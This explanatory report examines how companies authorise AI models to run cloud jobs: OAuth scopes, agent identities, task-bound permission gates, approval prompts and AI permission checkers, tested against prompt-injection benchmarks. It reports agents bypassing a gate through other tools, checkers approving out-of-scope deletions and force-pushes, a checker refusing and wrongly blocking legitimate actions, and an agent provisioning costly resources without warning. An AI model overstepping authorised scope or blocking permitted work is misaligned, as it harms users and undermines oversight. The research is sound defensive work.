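The manager's own credentials stopped the job earlier because the cloud checked them against the rules for `revenue_booked`. When a serverless function does the work, the cloud typically checks only whether the manager is allowed to start the function, and the manager is allowed to start `run_backfill`. The function then reads and writes data under its own role, a service identity that engineers attached when they deployed it. Finance also needs the function, so the role includes write access to `revenue_booked`. The function can therefore write to that table even though the manager isn't allowed to change it, the assistant might have no access to it, and a request for sales figures doesn't need it.

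The function's code often can't make up for the missing check, because AWS's agent gateway, for one, doesn't pass on the manager's name.

Functions can also start other functions, each with its own role. *ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how this can bypass access limits on AWS Lambda. Function A needed access to one database, but a careless rule also let it start any other function. Each function's data access looked correct on its own, but by calling A, the researchers got function B to write to a second database that A could not access directly.

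The tool ALPS derives least-privilege rules, which give a function only the permissions its task needs. It reads the function's source code, finds every call to a cloud service, identifies the file, table or other resource each call uses, and writes the matching permission rules for AWS, Google Cloud or Azure. In a demonstration of an attack, ALPS found that function A had no reason to start other functions and removed that permission, and the attack failed. A language model also adds checks to the code that block any call outside the derived list, even if someone later loosens the cloud's own rules. These checks added an average of 3.9 to 7.2 milliseconds per run, depending on the cloud.

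Shin and colleagues ran the tool on 8,322 real functions and report that it derived complete rules for 94.8% of them, although their counts by platform add up to 7,991 functions, or 96.0%. These percentages measure how often the tool could produce rules down to the individual resource, not how many of the functions would still work under those rules.

The failures matter for chat assistants because one of the two main causes was code whose target resource is set only at run time, for example by user input. `run_backfill` works this way, since the table's name is passed in the call. For such functions the tool could only write a broad rule, roughly "may write to the database service", which would allow writes to `revenue_booked`.

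ALPS also derives permissions from what the code needs, not what the person running it needs. If finance uses the function for revenue, the derived role will give everyone who runs the function access to revenue data. A company can fix this without new software by splitting the function into `run_sales_backfill` and `run_revenue_backfill`, giving each a role that covers only its own tables, and letting only finance start the revenue backfill.

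### What an OAuth token covers

Users usually lend an application their own permissions through the OAuth standard, for example to let a website read their calendar. The user's browser opens a page run by the service that holds the account. The user signs in there, so the application never receives the password, and then approves a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. The service then issues an access token, a string of characters that the application attaches to its requests.

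Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to connectors that a host reaches over the web:

1. The host sends the connector a request without a token.
2. The connector refuses. Its reply includes the address of a page describing where to sign in, and it should list the scopes the request needs.
3. The host opens the manager's browser, and the manager signs in and approves.
4. The sign-in service issues a token for that one connector.
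5. The host attaches the token to every later request. The connector has to reject tokens meant for any other service.

These steps cover only the link between the host and the connector. The connector must not pass the token on to the cloud because, as Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains, forwarded tokens can bypass security controls and make the logs misleading. The connector therefore needs a separate credential for the cloud, which could be a second token in the manager's name or the shared account `assistant-pipelines`. If it uses the shared account, the job runs under that account even when the manager has signed in personally.

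Authorisation is also optional in the protocol. A connector that runs on the user's computer should skip this procedure and take its credentials from its environment. On an engineer's laptop, those credentials could include a login with access to production systems.

Scopes tend to widen with use. If the connector doesn't name the scopes it needs, the host asks for every scope on the connector's published list. If a later request needs another scope, the host should ask for it together with the old ones, so that the application keeps the access it already had. Model Context Protocol's rationale for asking for the whole list is that a general-purpose chat application can't determine which scopes matter, so the sign-in service and the user should decide, but the sales manager can't determine that either.

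Even a short list of scopes does little to limit the assistant to the task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scope permits a type of operation, such as making transfers, without specifying the amount or the recipient. Similarly, a scope called `pipelines:run` would let the assistant run any pipeline for any dates.

Finer scopes don't solve this in general. For `run_backfill`, three tables and two environments give a manageable six combinations. But a single year contains 365 × 366 ÷ 2 = 66,795 possible date ranges, so a separate scope for each exact job would mean 400,770 scopes. A newer OAuth extension lets a permission include exact values, but Sharma and colleagues object that every call would then need its own approval. For a tool this simple, though, a rule rejecting jobs that cover more than 31 days would prevent the worst mistakes without finer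 scopes or the extension.

The protocol's maintainers acknowledge part of the gap in their roadmap of 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They say that authorisation is designed for a person with a browser, while callers are increasingly agents acting for a user who isn't there. Existing connectors rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted the protocol since Anthropic donated it, also expects agents to keep working long after the user's first message. The maintainers plan a standard way for agents to identify themselves and to pass narrower permissions to other agents, but the next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027 instead of this month.

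According to Model Context Protocol, a stable extension already lets companies grant access to connectors centrally through their own sign-in systems, so that staff find them connected when they first log in. This spares the sales manager a consent page that the manager couldn't have judged, and it leaves the choice of scopes entirely to the IT department.

### Agent identities from the cloud providers

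The large providers now also sell identities made for agents. Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID in May 2025, which puts agents in the same directory as a company's employees. Two months later, AWS introduced AgentCore Identity, which lets an agent access other services in its own name or on behalf of a user.

*Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, by the consultant Stevens (2026), describes a design on Google Cloud in which the agent acts as the employee for some connectors and as itself for others. The agent carries out one query with a token issued on the employee's behalf, but uses its own identity for the data warehouse BigQuery. It can't send email; a separate program does that after someone approves.

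This takes extra work when a company uses more than one provider. *From an Entra Sign-In to an Agent Session* (Stevens, 2026) covers staff who sign in with Microsoft while their agent runs on Google's cloud. The design has to check the Microsoft token, tie the session to the right employee and control who else can call the agent.

Giving an agent its own identity makes it easier to find in the logs and lets an administrator restrict it without affecting other software. However, that identity doesn't show which user made a request. If sales and finance use the same assistant, and it always acts under its own identity, requests from both departments run with the same permissions, much as they would under `assistant-pipelines`.

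### Permissions for one task

Several research groups have tried to tie permissions to the task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related sign-in standard. The user would issue a signed credential that lets a service verify that the caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person granted the permission it is using.

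The paper also proposes letting people state limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into rules that someone can inspect. It warns against leaving such limits in the prompt, because an agent with a credit card number and an instruction to stay within budget might do something unexpected, or an attacker might persuade it to ignore the instruction. Instead, the booking service would store the card and enforce the spending limit. Similarly, writing "never touch the accounts" in the assistant's instructions doesn't replace a rule in the cloud. The paper presents a design with example uses and a legal analysis, so it doesn't show how often the translation into rules would go wrong.

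Sharma and colleagues derive the permission from the user's request. Their system, PAuth, sends the request to every service involved, and each service uses a language model to work out the call it should expect. Suppose someone asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account. Chase works out that it should expect a request to pay Citi a quarter of that balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 to Citi goes through. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay anyone else, the system asks the user.

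In the researchers' tests, PAuth allowed all 100 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, shopping and office work, and blocked all 634 calls that they had altered to do something the user hadn't asked for. More than a quarter of the tasks needed at least five tool calls, so approving each call by hand would have been tedious.

Those perfect scores depend on Sharma and colleagues' assumption that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. The sales manager's request, "Refresh last month's figures", doesn't meet that assumption because it has 36 readings. If the services choose the wrong one, PAuth will permit the wrong job. PAuth also leaves the company's rules to a separate layer. An agent told to pay $100 isn't entitled to pay $499 just because a company rule caps payments at $500, and a clear request to recompute `revenue_booked` doesn't give the sales manager the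 right to do so.

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a gate between the agent and its tools. The agent must state a purpose from a fixed list for every call. If the call satisfies a written policy, the gate issues a signed permission for one action on one resource, with a budget and an expiry time. In the paper's banking example, the permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

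An agent can pass a permission on to a helper agent, but only in an equal or weaker form. If a is the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of times that agents may still pass the permission on, the helper's copy (marked ′) must satisfy:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A chain of helpers can never have more budget or time than the first agent had, and it must stop when d runs out. The budget limits the number of calls, not the money spent, so one permitted call to `run_backfill` could still start a long series of jobs.

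For sensitive values, the gate also checks where the value came from, because it doesn't treat the model's stated purpose as reliable. It accepts a payee the user named but rejects one who appears only in a document the agent read. The sales manager's sentence doesn't contain the name `sales_daily`, so whoever writes the policy would have to list the company's data catalogue as a trusted source. The permission identifies the agent and the session but not the person, so the company would have to add its own distinction between sales and finance.

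Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the gate on two prompt injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The last column shows the change in the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with the gate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | −7.2 points |
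| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | −2.0 points |

The reduction in attacks is large. The losses on ordinary tasks are less certain, because the researchers ran each condition once and the task sets were small. The 7.2-point loss is seven tasks out of 97. The researchers also wrote the policies themselves, with access to the benchmarks' tool descriptions and user tasks. Some attacks still worked against GPT-4o because the policy had missed a sensitive value or an untrustworthy field. A company whose staff make requests that nobody listed in advance should expect more of these gaps and more refusals.

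### Other routes to the same operation

Every gate of this kind protects only against calls that pass through it. Kodathala (2026) built one, *aiAuthZ*, that runs on a separate machine and ties each tool call to the last message that a verified user signed. It stopped every attack in tests with 15 models. But when Kodathala left the agent software's own command line, file and web tools switched on, the model used those to do the sensitive action, bypassing the gate. This didn't require an attacker who knew about the gate, because the model already had another way to do the job.

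The sales manager's company could easily have several such routes. An engineer may have put a gate in front of `run_backfill`, but the assistant may also have AWS's general-purpose connector or one that starts the same pipeline through its scheduler. Connectors that Google Cloud switches on by default can add another route.

Blocking every route except the gate is more reliable than trying to find them all. The company can give permission to start the job only to the gate's identity and remove that permission from the manager, the assistant and every other connector. A call by any other route then fails when the cloud checks its credentials. Kodathala does something similar with passwords and keys, which the gate holds and releases only after approving a call.

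A check that evaluates each call separately can also miss their combined effect. For example, thirty permitted calls to `delete_partition`, one for each day, would delete all of November's data.

### What narrow permissions cost

The evidence partly supports both of the usual objections to narrow permissions, that they block useful work and that they take a lot of effort to maintain. In a banking test, Kodathala's gate blocked all seven of the attackers' calls, but it also blocked one legitimate payment because the user had never paid that recipient before. People who use a tool only now and then often make first-time requests.

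Even specialists make mistakes when they write permission rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a customer-service policy with only eight permissions, then found with their own analysis tool that nobody could use `delete_customer`, because one rule required a permission that another prohibited. They found a similar conflict in their banking policy. Letting a model write the rules saves labour, but the model's rules blocked more work in tests with GPT-4o. Progent, an earlier system in which the model writes a policy for each task, completed 68.04% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 78.35% for the handwritten policies.

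AgentCap also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal. The score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7, giving 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. By default, the agent loses permission to change anything after the second refusal and loses all its permissions after the third. This makes sense against an attacker who is probing for gaps, but it also stops a sales manager's assistant from working if it guesses the wrong table three times.

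Granting broad permissions also carries risks. Shin and colleagues cite the security company Check Point, which found that 98% of serverless functions had more permissions than they needed and that 16% posed a critical risk. Check Point sells security products, so it has an interest in such numbers, but it is believable that engineers grant broad access because it is quicker and nobody complains when a function can do too much. Broad permissions are also hard to withdraw, since many unrelated jobs come to depend on them.

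Strict rules make most sense for jobs that write or delete, because wrongly allowing a refresh can change the accounts, while wrongly refusing one only delays the manager. For the sales manager's company, the sensible arrangement that takes the least work is probably to use the manager's own credentials where possible, split functions by department, and bar the assistant from deleting anything. This reuses rules that the company already maintains for its staff. Permissions for each task would be safer still, but with current tools, someone has to write and repair the policies.

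When a request is refused because the token lacks a scope it needs, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) sends the user back to the browser to approve more access. MCP recommends that connectors request related scopes together to reduce interruptions. PAuth requires the user to approve any unexpected call. With narrower permissions, the manager therefore has to answer more questions about exceptions to rules that an engineer wrote.

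## Whether asking someone to approve each action works

Asking the sales manager to approve an action protects the company only if the manager sometimes says no. Approval takes three main forms. With a prompt for each action, the host waits for the user to click a button before it runs any tool call that isn't on a list of safe ones. If the company let the assistant delete old data, one clean refresh of November's sales would produce 31 prompts, 30 for `delete_partition` and one for `run_backfill`. With plan review, the model first lists every action it intends to take. The user accepts, edits or rejects the plan, and the model carries out an approved plan without stopping. With a permission checker, a separate model or rule system allows or blocks each action the agent proposes, so the user no longer makes most of the decisions.

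Vendors increasingly choose among these options for their users. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, its permission checker, the default for many users of its coding agent Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A sales manager who uses one of those apps may therefore see very few approval prompts.

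### How often people refuse

People who see many prompts start to approve them without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans.

The 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that users were careless. Most prompts concern routine commands, and if one command in a thousand is dangerous, an attentive user will approve 99.9% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to insert a command that an attentive user would refuse.

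Anthropic had a research vendor test whether people block dangerous commands when asked for approval. The 1,053 participants were paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed six that testers had blocked.

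Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed about the same.

The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less reason to read each prompt. An engineer responsible for a real database would probably catch more than 13.6%. The artificial setting doesn't explain the fall from 17% to 5% as easily, because it was the same for all the testers. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been approving prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing the checker as its new default.

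Anthropic's figures from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Many users also switch the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions typed to the operating system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the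 files. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a person for approval can make a system less safe, because every prompt uses up some of the person's attention. Anthropic's figures can illustrate this. Suppose an agent proposes 500 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person who reviews all 500 and blocks 5% of the dangerous ones will stop 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 on average. If a filter sends the person only 20 actions, including six of the dangerous ones, and the person blocks 17% of those six, the average is 6 × 0.17 = 1.02. That is about twice as many, even though the other four dangerous actions run without review. But about nine of the ten still run, so a company shouldn't rely on prompts alone, however it sets the filter.

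### What a permission checker reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how such a checker works. Edits to files inside the project folder and actions that only read data go ahead without a check. A language model checks most other actions, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the checker's decision. It also removes tool results, since an outsider may have planted instructions in them.

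The checking model first gives a quick yes-or-no verdict and errs on the side of blocking. If that verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning through it before making a final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's own tests, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the checker took this to permit force-pushing, which overwrites the project's recorded history. A checker could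 similarly read "refresh last month's figures" as permission to delete the old ones.

Anthropic says the checker does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, which works only if they are able to judge those changes.

### Rules that nobody has stated

Unlike the testers' dangerous command, many harmful cloud jobs can't be recognised from their text, because the same call can be right for one person or on one day and wrong for another.

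*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's checker on cases of this kind in April. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 DevOps prompts that make the user's intent clear but leave the target, the potential damage or the level of risk unclear. In response to these prompts, the agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, 81.0% got through, partly because the checker never evaluated edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of all the actions. Among the 160 actions it did evaluate, the checker missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

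In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's coding agent, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The agents' permission checkers approved 54–93% of out-of-scope actions. They also blocked some authorised actions, and the blocking rates for the two groups were too close to show that the checkers could tell them apart.

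In one task, the agent had to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. Under the benchmark's answer, it could delete only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned.

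Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request, an explicit rule saying which objects the task may change. For the cleanup task, the statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to the user alex and the component `auth`. The checkers judged the recorded actions again, with and without the statement.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved in the original run | Approved on re-check, without → with scope statement | Authorised actions blocked on re-check, without → with |
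|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The totals differ because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Claude Code's rate without a statement differs between the two columns because the checker didn't always give the same verdict on the same action.

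The agents also behaved better. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the statements in place, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex, but only from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code, which left many tasks incomplete.

These are best-case results, because the statements encode the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. Yang and colleagues didn't test incomplete or incorrect statements, which a company might write. In a separate experiment they cite, which clarified only which environment was meant, agents still changed the wrong target in 40–49% of the runs that changed anything.

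A stronger checking model did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more out-of-scope actions with a stronger model from the same vendor. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

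Anthropic's 89% and the miss rates of 54–93% are compatible because a checker can recognise a command that would be destructive in almost any setting but cannot apply a rule that nobody has stated. UnderSpecBench found a similar problem in the agents themselves, which usually went wrong when the request didn't name a target.

For the sales manager's assistant, most of the dangerous mistakes depend on such rules. Nothing in `run_backfill("revenue_booked", ...)` looks destructive. The manager can't state the rule, having never heard of it, but the data engineers and the finance team could write it down once for everyone in sales:

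```
Requests from the sales team may recompute sales_daily and
sales_regional, for at most 31 days at a time.
They may not change revenue_booked or delete anything.
They may not change live data while finance is closing the month.
```

The first two rules should also be in the cloud permissions or in the function's own code. Even with complete statements, the products' checkers approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, whereas a correctly written permission blocks them every time. The last rule is harder to write as a permission because it depends on what another department is doing. A checker can apply it only if it can find this out, for example from a shared calendar.

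The checker must also be able to see what a call affects. A command to cancel a job often contains only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier tool result. In a version of the test that used the same checking procedure for several models, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they had the rules without the tool results, and 4% when they had both. The check is easier if the connector's calls use names such as `sales_daily` instead of internal numbers.

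A clear rule doesn't settle every case either. Codex's checker rates both how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run with scope statements, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them. The usual explanation was that the action was small, contained or reversible, which would be a poor reason to let someone in sales recompute the accounts.

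### People outside the software industry

There is little research on how people without technical training approve an agent's actions. In one study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

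One group of participants had to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed routine actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
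|---|---|---|
| The participant decides every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 46% |
| The participant sets rules beforehand | 10.9 | 67% |

The model in the second group passed all seven unrequested actions to participants for approval. Any that went ahead did so because a participant approved them, so a better checker could not have improved this result.

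Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, and these participants then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan cautions that this rate doesn't allow a clean comparison, because their prompts covered only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

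The people who decided every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6%. This doesn't show that non-experts are more careful, because Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which made it obvious that a lounge pass, for example, would cost money. There were also only 18 prompts, and more than a third were for unrequested actions. Some approvals were also reasonable. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as going too far because nobody had asked for it.

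Nobody seems to have published a study of non-experts approving real cloud jobs. The sales manager would face a harder task than Yan's participants, because the consequences of a backfill are much less familiar than those of a purchase. Existing products may not help much. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

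### What a good confirmation would show

More informative approval prompts seem to help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers from social media to approve or deny an agent's requests. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set at the start. For example, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a harmlessly named file that it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt and made 12 decisions.

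| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

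Most of the improvement came from adding information. Arranging it around the consequence may also have helped, but with only 20 people per version, the data are also consistent with no effect. Real users would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and would probably be less attentive.

Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's own words, the exact action as the software recorded it, its combined effect, and any gaps in the evidence. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared about similar things, including whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. For the refresh of November's sales, a confirmation along these lines might look like this, with invented numbers:

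```
You asked: "refresh last month's figures"

What changes       Daily sales for 1-30 November 2026,
                   in the live system and on the sales dashboard
Records            412,000 rows replaced
What else happens  6 regional offices receive a new report by email
Maximum cost       $40 (the job stops at this amount)
Can you undo it?   Figures: yes, until 18 December
                   Emails: no
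Not checked        Whether finance is using these figures
                   to close November

[Replace live figures]  [Use test copy]  [Ask finance]  [Cancel]
```

The company has to get the values on the approval form from its own systems, because a model that misinterprets a job will also describe it wrongly. The row count can come from a database query, and the answer about undoing the change should depend on whether a usable backup exists. "Maximum cost" is accurate only if something stops the job at that amount, which an estimate does not do. If a value is missing, the form should mark it as missing. Today's connectors, such as Google's `trigger_dag`, supply little of this information.

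Software can find out the effects of some commands by running them first. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. The paper's system, Caper, runs each shell command in a sealed-off workspace, records what it changed, and shows the result to a checking model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. On a benchmark, 6.7% of coding tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems.

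Caper works because everything stays inside one container without network access. `run_backfill` starts jobs on other machines, and one of those jobs sends email, so restoring the container would not reverse the effects. A cloud version would need a dry run, which reports what the command would do without doing it. The people who built the pipeline would have to provide one.

Even a clear confirmation form can go to someone who can't judge everything on it. The sales manager can judge the dates, the cost and whether the regional offices should get another email, but only finance can judge whether the figures may change this week. The "Ask finance" button should therefore send the same form to someone in finance. Waiting for their answer brings back some of the delay the company wanted to avoid. A company could require the long form only for jobs that change live data, and let test runs and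 read-only queries go ahead without it.

### Reviewing a plan instead

Having the user review a whole plan seems attractive because it requires one decision instead of many. It also lets the user see combined effects that separate prompts don't show, such as thirty small deletions that together erase a month's data.

The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans more carefully than prompts. But the rate comes from ordinary use rather than a test with planted dangers, and users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) recorded what 16 developers and other experienced users of coding agents asked for when they reviewed plans in Claude Code and Codex. Of 54 separate requests, 12 concerned how the plan was presented, 11 asked for clarification, eight steered the session, and only seven corrected or added a requirement for the software.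 Rejection rates also vary between products. In another deployment cited in the paper, engineers approved 82% of plans.

Developers skim plans too. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, and six said they skimmed, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the result later. A sales manager may not be able to reverse the work or inspect the result.

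Non-experts have trouble spotting flaws in plausible plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 crowdworkers plans that GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had written for everyday tasks such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the six plans were flawed, including one that put two currency transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, only 3–21% distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and group. Editing slightly improved the currency plan but lowered the average quality of the three good plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Current models write better plans, but that doesn't make the remaining errors easier for a non-expert to see.

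Checking the finished work may not make up for a weak plan review. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected outputs, but missed silent defects because they never produced the evidence that would have revealed those defects. Their confidence was about the same whether a task's defects were easy or hard to detect.

Accepting a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it either. When Felder and colleagues had agents carry out accepted plans, the agents failed to follow seven of the 18 commitments that reviewers had added using the built-in plan modes. Six of the seven concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages. With the researchers' own tool, which shows assumptions separately and attaches a check to each stage, agents failed to follow two of 33. Reviewing and revising took an average of 8.2 minutes in the built-in modes and 18.0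 minutes with the researchers' tool, which is longer than most managers would spend on a sales refresh.

Plan review is therefore most useful for a cloud job when the plan is short, describes results the user can recognise, and limits what can run afterwards. The manager could approve "replace the daily sales figures for 1 to 30 November", and the company's software could then issue a permission for only that call to `run_backfill`.

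## How a small request becomes a large bill

The sales manager's confirmation form had a line for the maximum cost, with an invented $40 in it. To fill in that line properly, someone has to work out what the job will cost. For a serverless function the arithmetic is short:

```
cost = runs × attempts per run
            × (request fee + memory × duration × rate)
       + whatever the runs start elsewhere
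```

The rate is the price of one gigabyte-second, meaning one gigabyte of memory reserved for one second.

Suppose shops send in the sales figures as files, and `run_backfill` starts one run for each file. November has 100,000 files, and each run needs 60 seconds with 2 GB of memory. AWS's long-standing list prices for Lambda in its main US region are $0.20 per million requests and $0.0000166667 per gigabyte-second, before discounts and the free monthly allowance. The memory and time cost 100,000 × 2 × 60 × $0.0000166667 = $200.00, and the requests add two cents, which works out to about a fifth of a cent per file.

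Suppose the manager types "last months figures", without an apostrophe, and the model takes this to mean the last twelve months. Only the start date changes in the tool call, from `2026-11-01` to `2025-12-01`. If every month has as many files as November, the job costs about $2,400. Retries can multiply the cost further. If every file fails three times, each time after the full 60 seconds, and succeeds on the fourth attempt, November alone costs $800 and the twelve months cost $9,601.

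The last column of the table adds a hypothetical charge of one cent per attempt for an outside service that looks up the address on each file.

| What the job covers | Attempts | Function alone | With the one-cent lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| November, no retries | 100,000 | $200 | $1,200 |
| November, three retries per file | 400,000 | $800 | $4,800 |
| Twelve months, no retries | 1,200,000 | $2,400 | $14,400 |
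| Twelve months, three retries per file | 4,800,000 | $9,601 | $57,601 |

The most expensive job costs 48 times as much as the cheapest, whatever the rates are. The lookup adds another factor of six, but it doesn't appear in the manager's sentence or the tool call.

### What the function starts

An account's limit on how many copies of a function can run at once also limits how fast the function's own charges grow. If the limit is a thousand copies, the November job takes 100 minutes and costs $2 a minute. More files would make the job longer but wouldn't raise the cost per minute. The services that a function calls can add charges much faster.

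Some data warehouses, for example, charge by the amount of data a query reads. If each run searched a 10 GB table for one shop's details, the 100,000 runs would read a million gigabytes. At an illustrative price of $5 per thousand gigabytes, that would add $5,000 to a $200 job. An engineer might not notice this when testing the function on one file, because a single query would cost five cents.

Virtual machines and graphics processors usually keep running up charges after the function that started them has finished. *I Followed the Official AWS Amplify Guide and was Charged $1,100* (2024) describes a developer's setup in which a single command started a database, a search service and a pipeline to copy data between them. The post lists search machines at $0.036 and $0.186 an hour. The more expensive one costs about $136 if it runs for a month.

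The running time of cloud functions can still be the largest charge on a bill. Vitkare (2026) asked Microsoft about an Azure invoice of 516,480 rupees for May, up from about 30,000 on the previous one. Computing charges had risen 29-fold, and the main item was the execution time of functions behind the company's website.

### Oversized resources

An agent can do what someone asked and still choose cloud services far too large for the job. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, describe a developer who told Claude Code to set up Azure infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent didn't check the size of the data, the price tiers or what the developer already had. It chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month for 35 MB of data, duplicated several other services and gave no warning. Six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for an environment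 that should have cost about $30. The database accounts for nearly all of the bill (6 × $375 = $2,250).

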